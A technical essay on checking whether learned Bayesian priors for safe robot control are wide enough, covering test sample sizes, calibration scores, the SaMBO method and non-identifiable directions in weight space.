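Suppose a tester records 1,000 transitions from each of ten robots and finds no misses. With ten independent systems, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 26 percent. Treating the transitions as 10,000 independent trials would wrongly lower that bound to 0.03 percent. Rothfuss and colleagues ran each new task with five random seeds and saw no safety violations. If they used four tasks, this result is compatible with violations on as many as 53 percent of tasks, and running more seeds would not lower that bound.

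Each state dimension of the free-flyer has an allowed miss rate of 0.0083, and checking it takes 358 systems without a miss. The same 358 systems can be used to check all six dimensions with no further correction, because if any dimension had a miss rate above 0.0083, it alone would produce at least one miss with probability at least 95 percent.

### One test for all six dimensions

The tester needs far fewer systems if a system counts as a single miss when its weights lie outside the credible set in at least one of the six dimensions. The six ellipsoids stay at the 99.17 percent level, but the allowed miss rate rises to 6 × 0.0083 = 0.05, so 59 systems without a miss are enough.

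This suffices for the theorem because the safety proof uses the separate probabilities only by adding them up:

P(failure) ≤ P(the prior misses in any dimension) + Σᵢ P(the noise bound fails in dimension i) ≤ 0.05 + 6 × 0.0083 = 0.10.

Lew and colleagues bound the prior's term by adding six allowances of 0.0083. Testing the whole term directly against a bound of 0.05 serves the same purpose, but it gives less information about each dimension, since a single dimension could account for the entire 0.05.

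The allowance can also be split unevenly between prior and noise. Allowing 0.08 for the prior and 0.02 for the noise still adds up to 0.10, but cuts the number of systems required from 59 to 36. The confidence radius grows only slightly, because it depends weakly on the noise allowance. At the start of the mission, with all prior eigenvalues equal, it grows from 10.5σ to 10.7σ.

A harder problem is that good priors often fail the 59-system test. One with a joint miss rate of exactly 0.05 satisfies the requirement but passes less than 5 percent of the time. Allowing k misses makes the test kinder to good priors, provided that J is large enough for

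Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(J, j) 0.05ʲ 0.95ᴶ⁻ʲ ≤ 0.05.

Here C(J, j) is the number of ways to choose j systems from J. The condition is a form of Wilks's 1941 formula, which *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) states in general form. Nuclear engineers have used the formula since the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), which also lists the figure of 59. The table shows how often priors with different true miss rates would pass.

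| Test systems | Misses allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 30% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 44% | 5.0% |
| 124 | 2 | 98% | 87% | 55% | 5.0% |

The tester has to pick a row in advance, because someone who starts with 59 systems, adds 34 after one miss and adds another 31 after a second miss will pass a prior with a 5 percent miss rate about 9 percent of the time. A prior that passes once can also fail a repeat of the test. If the true miss rate is 1 percent, a second group of 59 systems has a 45 percent chance of containing a miss. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai call it a weakness of this method in reactor safety that repeating the analysis often gives a higher limit.

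The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a valid bound for any number of misses k and any sample size. Its one-sided 95 percent upper limit is the 0.95 quantile of a Beta(k + 1, J − k) distribution. The two-sided interval runs from the 0.025 quantile of Beta(k, J − k + 1), or zero if k = 0, to the 0.975 quantile of Beta(k + 1, J − k). Three misses among 100 systems give an upper limit of 7.6 percent and a two-sided interval from 0.6 to 8.5 percent, so this prior would not qualify despite its observed miss rate of 3 percent.

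Approximate intervals are risky at such low rates. The usual normal-approximation interval shrinks to zero width when there are no misses, and GS and colleagues reject it as unsafe near zero. Wilson's interval behaves better, but *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers Clopper–Pearson because Wilson's can still have too little coverage in small samples. With Wilson's interval, 52 systems with no misses would seem to be enough, but a prior with a 5 percent miss rate would pass that test 7 percent of the time. Conformal methods need fewer systems than any of these tests because their guarantee holds on average over possible validation sets.

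### How many training systems, and how varied

The size of the test group doesn't depend on the number of weights or anything else about the model, so it makes sense to set this group aside first and divide the remaining systems between training and temperature fitting.

More training systems usually help, with diminishing returns. *Learning to Infer* (2026) trains networks to estimate the parameters of statistical models, and their error on 5,000 separate test tasks kept falling as the training set grew from 12,500 to 200,000 tasks. Part of this improvement came from longer training. With the number of training steps fixed, going from 50,000 to 200,000 tasks lowered the error relative to maximum likelihood only from 0.36 to 0.34. When Dhar and colleagues halved their training datasets, calibration error on unseen datasets rose only from 5.41 to 5.83 percent.

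The evidence is mixed on whether it is better to add more systems or more data per system. In the experiments of Rothfuss and colleagues, doubling the number of tasks improved optimisation more than doubling the points per task. But in *Meta-Learning Linear Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025), nine tasks with at least 500 points each generally gave lower errors than 50 tasks with at least 20 points each, because the individual regressions were better. That comparison measures the accuracy of point predictions, though, and nine systems would still be too few to estimate the prior's width well.

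Variety helps when it makes the training systems more like the ones the model will face. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compares uniform sampling of training tasks with sampling that favours diversity, and finds that similarity to the test tasks matters more than diversity alone. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) meta-learns to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. The method's average error was 3.06 when the training pool included at least three quarters of the test architectures, and 7.47 when it included less than a quarter. For the free-flyer, these results favour drawing training payloads from the whole stated population over adding exotic ones.

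### Which inputs to record

The robot's inputs should excite every feature, because otherwise an error in the prior may not show up in the recordings. For example, the free-flyer's unknown dynamics include a term in the squared angular velocity, so a recording in which the robot never turns can't show whether the prior is wide enough for that term.

Lew and colleagues have a rule for choosing informative inputs. While exploring, their controller favours states and controls for which

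½ Σᵢ log(1 + φᵢᵀΛᵢ⁻¹φᵢ)

is large, because this is the information that one observation would provide under the model. The rule is a poor guide for checking the prior, however. If the prior is wrongly narrow in some direction, φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is small there, and the rule steers the robot away from the inputs that would expose the error. The tester should add inputs chosen without the model, such as random forces and torques over the whole permitted range.

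The recordings should also contain the inputs that the deployed controller will choose, since prediction accuracy in other states is less relevant to safety. The simplest way to get such recordings is to run that controller on the held-out systems. A new temperature changes the controller's plans, so the tester should fit the temperature first and then record the test group with the final controller.

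The first steps of a recording are the most useful for testing the prior. For a model with one weight, a feature that always equals 1, noise variance 1 and a correct prior standard deviation of 10, the predicted variance is 101 at the first step and 1.99 after one observation. If the prior's standard deviation is wrongly set to 5, these variances are 26 and 1.96, so the error is almost undetectable after a single observation. With many weights, the error stays detectable for longer because each observation informs only one direction in weight space. The calibration measure of Rothfuss and colleagues always conditions on at least one observation, so it never tests the prior alone. A tester can collect more first steps by resetting the model to its prior and starting the robot from different states, but these all come from one system.

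### Simulated, logged and real systems

A simulator can supply thousands of independent payloads with known physical parameters, and unsafe manoeuvres in it do no damage. Lew and colleagues ran 250 randomised free-flyer missions for each setting they compared, over four times as many as the joint test needs. If they had checked the prior on these systems and found no misses, they could have concluded that its joint miss rate was below 1.2 percent.

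A simulator contains only the variation its programmers put in. When the real robot failed to reach the goal, Lew and colleagues attributed some of these failures to noisy measurements and to mismatch between simulation and reality. Simulated systems are therefore good for training and for fitting the temperature, but the test group should consist of real systems wherever possible. This is laborious but feasible for the free-flyer. The tester could draw 59 combinations of mass, inertia and offset at random and bolt matching weights to the robot.

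Logs from past missions are real and easy to obtain, but they often come from cautious controllers. Rothfuss and colleagues deliberately reproduce this situation by collecting their training data with SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries a setting only when its model implies that the setting is safe. Their logs therefore contain only safe outcomes.

Suppose one controller setting causes vibration whose level, measured relative to a safety limit, follows a standard normal distribution across robots, with negative values being safe. If past operators used the setting only on robots where it was safe, the logs contain only the negative half of the distribution. A normal prior fitted to them has mean −0.80 and standard deviation 0.60. Its 95 percent interval contains about 95 percent of the logged robots but only 63 percent of all robots. Holding out some of the logged robots would not reveal the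 problem, because they went through the same selection.

Rothfuss and colleagues saw no violations even though their data were collected cautiously, perhaps because they meta-learn with F-PACOH, which stays cautious where data are missing. They warn that it may fail with too little data or with tasks that differ systematically from the target. A tester who has to use logs should compare the logged states and controls with those expected in deployment, and run extra trials where they differ. Payloads that operators refused to carry and missions they aborted also belong in the population.

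### Using the test group more than once

If a prior fails the test, adjusting the penalty, retraining and testing again on the same systems makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. Suppose someone tries 20 priors, each with a true miss rate of 5 percent, and their misses are independent of one another. The chance that at least one prior has no misses on the 59 test systems is about 63 percent. The problem gets worse if the tester looks at which payloads caused the misses and adjusts the model to suit them.

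*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a different setting. A language model proposed changes to a classification program for 200 rounds, and each method for choosing which changes to accept was applied to the same evaluation data every round. With existing methods, up to 20.7 percent of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The figure fell to zero with the paper's own method, in which the language model receives only the decision to accept or reject each change, and the permitted error is divided among all possible sequences of decisions.

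The same reasoning allows a few repeated tests of a prior if the tester learns only "pass" or "fail", not how many systems missed or which ones, and stops at the first pass. Each new attempt then follows only fails, so the test data can't otherwise influence the next prior. Five attempts need an error allowance of 0.05/5 = 0.01 each, which raises the number of systems required without a miss from 59 to 90.

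A fresh test group avoids these restrictions. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), for example, bases its final decision on new confirmation scenarios. One harmless kind of tuning is to widen all six ellipsoids by a common factor until they contain all 59 test systems. Wilks's formula still gives 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.05, but only if the features, the prior mean and the ellipsoids' shape stay as they were before the test.

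## Scoring held-out predictions and choosing a prior by the scores

The tester replays the recordings of the held-out systems one at a time. For each system, the model starts from the prior, with mean θ̄₀ and precision Λ₀, and predicts the first recorded transition. The tester scores this prediction against what the robot did, updates the model with the transition, and repeats these steps for each later transition until the recording ends. The tester then resets the model to the prior for the next system.

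The scores are best reported separately for each number of observations seen. In the earlier example with one weight, the prior's standard deviation is 5 but should be 10. At the first prediction, the squared error is on average 3.9 times the predicted variance. Over the first 100 predictions, the ratio averages 1.03, which makes the model look excellent.

Pooling can also hide failures far from the data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) compares a Bayesian meta-learner with a deterministic one. The two performed almost identically near the observations they had adapted to. Farther away, the deterministic model put nearly all its probability on a single disease score, and its calibration error was 0.64, compared with 0.39 for the Bayesian model.

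For a given number of observations, each system contributes one score, and the spread between systems gives the standard error.

### What each score measures

The scores all use the standardised error z, which is the outcome minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation.

ALPaCA's meta-training maximises the log predictive density, and here we compute the same score on held-out systems. For a normal prediction with variance v, it equals −½ log(2πv) − ½z². *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) explains that its average over test data estimates, up to a constant, how close the predictions are to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes it good for comparing two priors. The score means little on its own, since recording positions in centimetres instead of metres lowers it by 4.6.

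A coverage curve plots, for each level p, the share of outcomes inside the central p interval. Where the curve lies below the diagonal, the intervals are too narrow. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, describe a histogram that serves the same purpose, built from the probability that the model gave to values below each outcome. These probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1 if the predictions are right. A U-shaped histogram is a sign that the intervals are too narrow, and a hump in the middle is a sign that they are too wide.

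Coverage is averaged over inputs as well as systems, so the free-flyer's model could be overconfident when the robot spins and too cautious when it glides, and still have a perfect curve. Conformal methods, which adjust intervals using held-out data, also cannot guarantee coverage at each input without further assumptions, according to *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026). It therefore helps to draw separate curves for different kinds of motion.

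Calibration error condenses a curve into one number. Kuleshov and colleagues choose levels p₁ to pₘ, find the share p̂ⱼ of outcomes below each predicted pⱼ-quantile, and compute

Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²,

with all weights wⱼ equal to 1 in their experiments. Like the absolute gaps in the PACOH tests, squared gaps do not distinguish narrow intervals from wide ones. They also give little weight to the tails. If a quantile that should exceed 99.17 percent of outcomes exceeds only 95 percent, the gap adds 0.0017 to the score. A harmless gap of ten percentage points near the median adds 0.01.

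The normalised squared error is z², or for several outputs eᵀS⁻¹e, where e is the vector of prediction errors and S is its predicted covariance. Engineers use it to test Kalman filters, which track a hidden state, such as an aircraft's position and velocity, by alternately predicting and correcting it. ALPaCA's update is a Kalman filter whose hidden state, the weights, never changes, so the same tests apply. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (Chen, Biggie and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. One uses errors in the predicted observations and needs only recorded data, while the other uses errors in the hidden state, so it needs a simulation or an external reference.

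If the model is right, the normalised squared error of n outputs follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom and mean n. The total over N independent systems has Nn degrees of freedom. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) gives the usual two-sided test, which rejects a filter if its errors are too small or too large. A safety tester needs only the upper limit. For the first predictions on 59 free-flyers, each with six outputs, the average should be 6, and an average above 6.76 is evidence at the 5 percent level that the prior is too narrow. This test detects true standard deviations 10 percent larger than predicted about 82 percent of the time.

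Passing a check on held-out predictions is weaker evidence about the hidden state than about the predictions. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a drone-tracking filter had smaller prediction errors than expected, but the statistic for its hidden state averaged 23.29 instead of 4.

Researchers measure sharpness, or how narrow the predictions are, by the average variance, the average standard deviation or the average width of the 95 percent interval. These measures don't use the outcomes, so they can't detect overconfidence. They are useful for choosing between priors that have already passed a coverage test.

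### Twenty systems with a perfect average

Suppose a tester makes one first-step prediction for each of twenty held-out systems. Nineteen predictions have a normalised squared error of 0.5 and one has an error of 10.5. The mean is (19 × 0.5 + 10.5)/20 = 1, which is what a correct prior should give. But the last system is √10.5 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations from its prediction.

| Score | These twenty systems | Expected from a correct prior |
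|---|---|---|
| Mean normalised squared error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average log density, relative to the model's own expectation | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage of 95% interval | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage of 99.17% interval | 95% | 99.17% |
| Variance of the normalised squared errors | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Largest error, in standard deviations | 3.2 | 2.1 (median) |

The predictions easily pass the chi-square test, since the total is 20 and the two-sided 95 percent limits are 9.6 and 34.2. The log density does not reveal a problem either, because for normal predictions it depends on the outcomes only through the normalised squared errors. Widening all the predictions would lower the average log density, which is highest when the mean normalised squared error is 1, as it is here. Yet the predictions would have to be 23 percent wider for the 99.17 percent interval to contain the twentieth system.

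Even with a correct prior, there is a 15 percent chance that at least one of twenty outcomes falls outside its 99.17 percent interval, so one miss doesn't prove that the prior is too narrow. The size of the miss is stronger evidence, because the chance of an error this large among twenty is only 2.4 percent. A sensible tester would find out what that robot was carrying. If its payload was unusually heavy, the prior may be too narrow for all similar payloads, even though it predicted the other nineteen outcomes well.

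Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated tracking problem. They ran one filter with the true noise settings and another with quite different ones, and both had a mean normalised squared error of 2, the correct value. Its variance was 4 for the correct filter and about 5.75 for the other, so they add a variance term to their tuning score. This would help in the twenty-system example, although the sample variance is very noisy with so few systems.

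Errors in opposite directions can cancel even when every system behaves alike. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) gives an example in which a filter has the right variances for two state variables but leaves out the correlation between them. After rescaling by the filter's stated covariance, the true variance is 25 percent too large in one direction and 25 percent too small in another, yet the mean normalised squared error is exactly 2, the same as for a correct covariance. The variance check of Chen and colleagues would hardly help, since the variance of the normalised squared error would be 4.25 instead of 4.

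To find such errors, the tester can estimate the covariance matrix of the standardised errors across systems and look at its largest eigenvalue. If the prior is correct, the true value is 1, but sampling error raises the estimate. With six outputs and 59 systems, the estimate will typically be about 1.6, so the tester should compare it with estimates from data simulated from the model.

### Counting only the errors that matter

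A conservative prior is allowed to be too wide but not too narrow, so a score that treats both errors alike can rank an unsafe prior above a safe one.

The log density has this problem too, although it penalises narrow predictions more than wide ones. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed and two models have the right mean, but one has standard deviations 30 percent too small and the other 60 percent too large. Their expected log densities fall short of the best possible by 0.164 and 0.165 respectively, so the narrow model scores slightly better. Yet its 99.17 percent interval misses 6.5 percent of outcomes, nearly eight times the permitted rate, while the wide model's interval misses about one in 40,000.

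Deshpande and colleagues show that the score can also be misleading about parameters. They generated data whose noise grows with the input and fitted a straight line with constant noise. Artificially widening the distribution over the line's parameters raised the log density on test data, because the extra width made up for the noise the model lacked. The exact posterior's 95 percent interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07, while the best-scoring approximation's was −0.29 to 1.99. Conversely, if a model assumes too much noise, a prior that is too narrow can improve its score.

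To make the calibration error one-sided, so that it penalizes only undercoverage, the tester can replace each squared gap with max(0, pⱼ − cⱼ)², where cⱼ is the coverage of the central pⱼ interval. A simpler option is to count the systems that fall outside the interval at the level the controller uses and put a Clopper–Pearson limit on the miss rate. Either score would be perfect for a model whose predictions are far too wide, so choosing a prior also requires a measure of width.

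### SaMBO: the narrowest prior that passes

Rothfuss and colleagues combine the two in SaMBO, their method for safe Bayesian optimisation. SaMBO searches for the input that minimises an unknown function f while keeping another unknown function q at or below zero. For example, f might be a robot's position error and q its vibration minus the safety limit. The optimiser tries only inputs where the upper end of the confidence interval for q is below zero. If the interval is too narrow, the optimiser may try an input that damages the robot.

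SaMBO learns its priors with F-PACOH, which keeps the learned prior close to a plain Gaussian process where data are scarce. Two parameters of that plain process must still be chosen, and SaMBO chooses both from the data. The kernel variance ν sets how large the functions can be, and the lengthscale l sets how slowly they vary. A small ν or a large l gives narrow intervals.

For each training system, it conditions the plain Gaussian process on the first t observations and predicts all the later ones. It then computes the calibration frequency

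(1/20) Σ_α 1[ share of later observations inside the α interval ≥ α ],

where α takes 20 equally spaced values from 0.8 to 1.0, and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This is a one-sided score, since extra coverage at any level does no harm. SaMBO averages it over every t from 1 to one less than the number of observations, and then over systems. It also repeats the calculation with each dataset in reverse order. The average predictive standard deviation over the same splits measures the width.

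The choice of ν and l is then a constrained minimisation:

minimise the average standard deviation, subject to average calibration frequency ≥ 1.

For the model of q, the constraint requires every level to pass on every split of every system, because the frequency can't exceed 1. For f, where errors waste time but don't compromise safety, Rothfuss and colleagues lower the threshold to 0.95.

Evaluating one pair (l, ν) means fitting a Gaussian process to every split of every dataset, so SaMBO tries to use few evaluations. Its frontier search relies on both the width and the calibration frequency rising with ν and falling with l. If a pair passes, the search can discard every pair with a larger ν and a smaller l, because those would also pass but be wider. If a pair fails, it can discard every pair with a smaller ν and a larger l, because those would fail too. The remaining candidates lie in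 a band between two staircase-shaped frontiers. The search finds the largest rectangle in this band and evaluates the point in it that guarantees the most progress whether that point passes or fails. At the end, it returns the narrowest pair that passed.

Rothfuss and colleagues say that the width is provably monotonic. That the calibration frequency is monotonic in l is only a rule of thumb, and it fails when ν is smaller than the variance of the data. They avoid this case by standardising the data and searching only values of ν from 1 to 6.

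They also prove that the search needs at most 3^⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ evaluations to come within a fraction ε of the worst possible error. This bound grows like (1/ε)^1.59, while a grid needs about (1/ε + 1)² evaluations. For ε = 1/16, the search needs at most 81 evaluations and the grid about 289. The experiments used only 20, for which the theorem guarantees just ε = 1/4, but in the plotted example the search was already very close to the optimum.

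### What the SaMBO experiments establish

Rothfuss and colleagues tested SaMBO on two families of synthetic functions, with 40 training systems each, and on a simulation of Argus, a precision motion robot for inspecting semiconductor wafers. The Argus experiment had 20 training systems with 400 observations each. They aimed to tune three controller gains so that the robot settled quickly without harmful vibration. They evaluated each method on at least four new systems, with five random seeds per system.

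The most informative experiment deliberately tried unsafe settings in the simulator. Rothfuss and colleagues ran 200 steps of safe optimisation for each pair of lengthscale and variance on a grid and recorded the largest value of q. No pair that met the calibration constraint caused safety violations, but some that failed it did. The optimiser found good settings much faster with the full method than with the plain Gaussian process, again without violations.

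This is good evidence that the calibration frequency is related to safety, but the threshold matters a lot. In the plotted grid, the frequency ranges only from about 0.998 to 1, while the largest value of q ranges from far below zero to well above it, so a threshold of 0.99 would have accepted the unsafe pairs.

The constraint is also much stricter than calibration. At the last split only one observation remains, so the share inside any interval is either 0 or 1, and the model passes at α = 0.8 only if that observation lies inside the 80 percent interval. A calibrated model fails this one time in five. With 20 independent systems, it would pass all the last splits only 1.2 percent of the time. For normal errors, the intervals typically have to be about 65 percent wider than calibrated ones to pass these splits alone, and the other splits add further constraints. The clean runs may be due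 as much to this extra width as to accurate measurement of calibration. The rule becomes stricter with every system added, so more data can make the chosen prior wider even when the systems are no more varied.

The calibration check also covers only the plain Gaussian process, and only on later data from the training systems. Rothfuss and colleagues report no calibration frequency for the prior that F-PACOH then learns, so the evidence for that prior is that no violations occurred on the new systems. If there were only four new systems, this result excludes only failure rates above 53 percent.

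For Argus, the "systems" are different step sizes, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, on the same simulated robot. The experiment shows that the prior transfers between movements, but it doesn't test transfer to another robot with different friction or a different load.

A tester could keep SaMBO's basic rule for the free-flyer and fix most of these problems. The calibration check should use the systems set aside for choosing the width, apply to the learned prior itself, and include predictions made before any observation. It should also cover the level the free-flyer's controller needs, 99.17 percent. SaMBO's highest level is 1.0, which a normal prediction passes automatically because its interval is infinite. If SaMBO's 20 levels include both endpoints, the next one down is 98.9 percent. Instead of using the all-or-nothing threshold, the tester could require the upper confidence limit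 on the miss rate to be low enough. The tester would then evaluate the chosen prior on the untouched test group.

### Training for calibration directly

SaMBO adjusts two numbers without changing the training objective. *Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (Iwata and Kumagai, 2023) instead includes calibration in the objective, and meta-learns a Gaussian process together with a calibrator that corrects its predictions.

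For a new system, the Gaussian process first adapts to 10 to 30 observations. The model then computes each observation's cumulative probability under its predictive distribution. It places a small normal curve at each probability, and the cumulative sum of the curves gives an increasing function that relabels the predicted probabilities. The final prediction mixes the relabelled and original versions. Every step has a closed form, so gradient descent can train the whole model through the adaptation. The objective is a weighted average of squared prediction error and calibration loss on other observations from the same system. The calibration loss is the average absolute gap between predicted and observed cumulative probabilities.

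Iwata and Kumagai split their data by system, using 60 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table shows calibration errors after 30 observations. The comparison model is a similar Gaussian process meta-trained by likelihood, without a calibrator.

| Dataset | Test systems per split (approx.) | Likelihood training | With meta-learned calibrator |
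|---|---|---|---|
| AHM, heat and moisture across North America | 73 | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| MAT, temperature across North America | 73 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| School, exam scores | 22 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Tafeng, grocery purchases | 3 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| Sales, weekly product sales | 10 | 0.099 | 0.076 |

The improvement is larger than it looks because each test used 30 outcomes per system, and on 30 outcomes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected error of about 0.06. Neither model therefore has any avoidable error on School, and the calibrator removes about 70 percent of the avoidable error on AHM. The largest gain, on Tafeng, comes from only about three test systems per split. Prediction accuracy hardly changed on most datasets. Iwata and Kumagai write that their method had the lowest combined error in every case, but in their results other methods do better on School and on Tafeng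 with 10 or 20 observations.

Iwata and Kumagai's method has the wrong target for a safety check, because training with its two-sided loss narrows cautious predictions as readily as it widens overconfident ones. In the one-dimensional example they plot, the calibrator mostly narrowed the intervals. They measure calibration only at levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Like the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues, the calibrator does not provide a wider ellipsoid of weights.

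*CLUE* (2025) puts a different condition into the training loss. Among all predictions with a stated variance of u, the average squared error should also be u. This is stricter than an overall coverage curve, and it would expose the random uncertainties that looked almost perfectly calibrated in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. But it still penalises predictions that are too wide and too narrow alike, and because it averages squared errors, it can hide a failure on one system in twenty.

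Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, come closer to SaMBO's approach of minimising width subject to coverage. They keep an ordinary Gaussian process for the mean and fit a separate set of kernel parameters θ for the quantiles. For each level δ, they choose θ to minimise Σ β²σ²(θ, xᵢ) over a calibration set, where the multiplier β is set so that a share δ of the calibration outcomes falls below the quantile. Because they change the lengthscale as well as the overall scale, the intervals can stay narrow near the data without becoming very wide farther away.

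On seven standard datasets, this gave much narrower intervals than the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues, with similar calibration errors. On Boston housing prices, the average 95 percent interval shrank from 1.4 to 0.76. On a large dataset of Facebook comments, it shrank from 1.7 to 0.6, again with almost the same calibration error, but the average log density fell sharply, by 4.9 per outcome. The most likely explanation is that some outcomes lay very far outside the new intervals, which neither calibration error nor average width can detect. A very low log density is therefore a useful warning, even though log density can't establish that a prior is conservative.

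Capone and colleagues state that coverage at each level is within 1/(N + 1) of the target, where N is the number of calibration points. The usual argument for such a bound requires θ to be fixed before looking at the calibration data, but they choose θ using those same data. This favours values of θ whose intervals happen to be short on those data, so a cautious user would choose θ on one set and β on another. Each of their datasets also comes from a single source and is split by data point. For a learned prior, each calibration point would have to be a system.

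Pion and Vazquez offer a method with an explicitly conservative setting. It keeps the mean of a Gaussian process but replaces its normal error distribution with a more flexible one, fitted to standardised errors from cross-validation. For calibration, a user can choose the fit that makes the predicted probabilities closest to uniform. The conservative setting instead uses an upper quantile of the posterior distribution for the variance, in case the observed errors were small by luck. They developed the method for noise-free observations of a single function, not for families of systems.

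The same idea applies to the twenty systems. With a normal error model and a flat prior on the logarithm of the variance, the 95 percent upper limit on the variance is 20/10.85 = 1.84 times the stated variance, which makes the intervals 36 percent wider. The twentieth system is then 2.4 standard deviations from its prediction, inside the 99.17 percent interval. With 200 systems and the same average error, the intervals would widen by only about 9 percent, and a system with that error would still be outside the 99.17 percent interval.

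## What predictive scores reveal about the parameters, and what they miss

The assumption on the prior is about a system's true weights, but the tester sees only outcomes, which combine the effect of the weights with noise. A learned prior can therefore have almost perfect predictive coverage on held-out systems while its credible set does not contain many of their true weights.

### Noise hides a narrow prior

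Suppose a weight's feature always equals 1, and the learned prior gives the weight a variance of 1 when its true variance across systems is 4. The prior's nominal 95 percent interval then contains the true weight for only 67 percent of systems. The noise affects how easily a tester can detect this undercoverage from first-step predictions.

| Noise variance | Predicted variance | Actual variance | Coverage of 95% predictive interval | Predictions needed |
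|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 78.5% | about 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 14 | 91.8% | about 140 |
| 100 | 101 | 104 | 94.7% | about 9,300 |

The last column gives the number of predictions needed for the fault to reach two standard errors. This number is based on the average squared error, whose logarithm has a standard error of about √(2/n) after n independent predictions. Counting misses of the 95 percent interval is less efficient and would take more than 16,000 predictions in the last row. Each prediction has to come from a different system.

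What matters is the ratio r of the variance that the prior contributes to a prediction to the variance of the noise. In ALPaCA this is φᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ. If the true weights vary c times as much as the prior states, the outcomes have

(1 + cr)/(1 + r)

times the predicted variance. When r is large, this is close to c and the fault is obvious. When r is close to zero, it is close to 1 whatever c is.

For the simulated free-flyer, r depends strongly on how hard the robot pushes. Lew and colleagues allow forces of up to 0.15 N, use three-second time steps and give the velocity noise a variance of 10⁻⁷. At full thrust, differences in mass between payloads add 83 times as much variance to the next velocity as the noise does. At a tenth of full thrust the ratio is 0.83, and at a hundredth it is 0.008, slightly worse than in the last row of the table. This matters in practice because their real robot began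 its mission with a manoeuvre that used almost no thrust, to learn the tilt of its test table. We would learn very little from the first steps of such a mission about whether the prior is wide enough for the mass.

### Thirty-two small errors

Problems remain even without noise. Suppose a tester knows the 32 weights of each of 100 training systems exactly, and these weight vectors follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The learned prior uses their average θ̄ and their sample covariance S, computed with a divisor of 99.

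For a new system, θ − θ̄ has covariance 1.01Σ, where the extra 0.01 comes from the error in the average. At any input chosen in advance, the noise-free prediction error divided by its predicted standard deviation is

φᵀ(θ − θ̄)/√(φᵀSφ),

which follows √1.01 times a t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. The nominal 95 percent interval therefore covers P(|t| ≤ 1.96/√1.01) ≈ 94.6 percent of new systems. Almost any tester would accept that.

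The credible ellipsoid contains the new weights if

T² = (θ − θ̄)ᵀS⁻¹(θ − θ̄) ≤ 46.19,

where 46.19 is the 95 percent quantile of the chi-square distribution with 32 degrees of freedom. But T², known as Hotelling's statistic, doesn't follow that distribution when S is an estimate. It follows

1.01 · (32 · 99/68) · F ≈ 47.05 F,

where F has an F distribution with 32 and 68 degrees of freedom. The weights are inside the ellipsoid only if F ≤ 0.98, which happens for about 49 percent of new systems. At the free-flyer's level of 99.17 percent, single predictions cover 99.0 percent and the ellipsoid about 70 percent.

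The two figures differ so much because the fitted prior is wrong by different amounts in different directions. Its standard deviation is typically less than half the proper value in the worst direction and about one and a half times the proper value in another. A prediction at a typical input mixes many directions, so the effects of the too-narrow and too-wide ones largely cancel. T² divides the error in each direction by the fitted variance there, so the narrow directions dominate it. Its mean is 48.5 instead of 32, and 48.5 is already above the threshold.

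The coverage of the nominal 95 percent ellipsoid improves slowly with more training systems, reaching about 93 percent with 1,000. If the weights vary in only four directions and the fitted prior is restricted to those directions, 100 systems are enough for the same coverage. The free-flyer's four physical quantities suggest that its weights might vary this way.

### Directions the data never excite

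Some faults in a prior go undetected however much validation data the tester collects. Suppose a vector v satisfies φᵀv = 0 at every recorded input. Adding any multiple of v to the weights then changes none of the outcomes. Adding c²vvᵀ to the prior covariance changes neither the variances of the predictions nor the covariances between them. The original prior and the wider one therefore receive the same score, even if the tester scores whole recordings jointly.

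Economists call such parameters non-identified. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, give an example from the labour market. Suppose an economist observes only how wages and employment vary together. Many combinations of supply and demand produce the same pattern, so the data confine the elasticity of labour supply to an interval but give no evidence for one value inside it over another. A larger sample never changes how the prior spreads its probability over that interval. Priors that differ only in this respect have the same marginal likelihood, which ALPaCA's training maximises.

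If the training data have the same gap as the validation data, the likelihood has no effect on the prior's width in the missing direction, so the penalty that Lew and colleagues place on the prior covariance would shrink that width.

The data can still move a weight's posterior away from its prior even if they don't excite that weight. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) shows that a non-identified model always contains some quantities whose prior and posterior are identical, but a particular weight need not be one of them. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows how data can be informative about a non-identified parameter when the prior makes it depend on identified ones.

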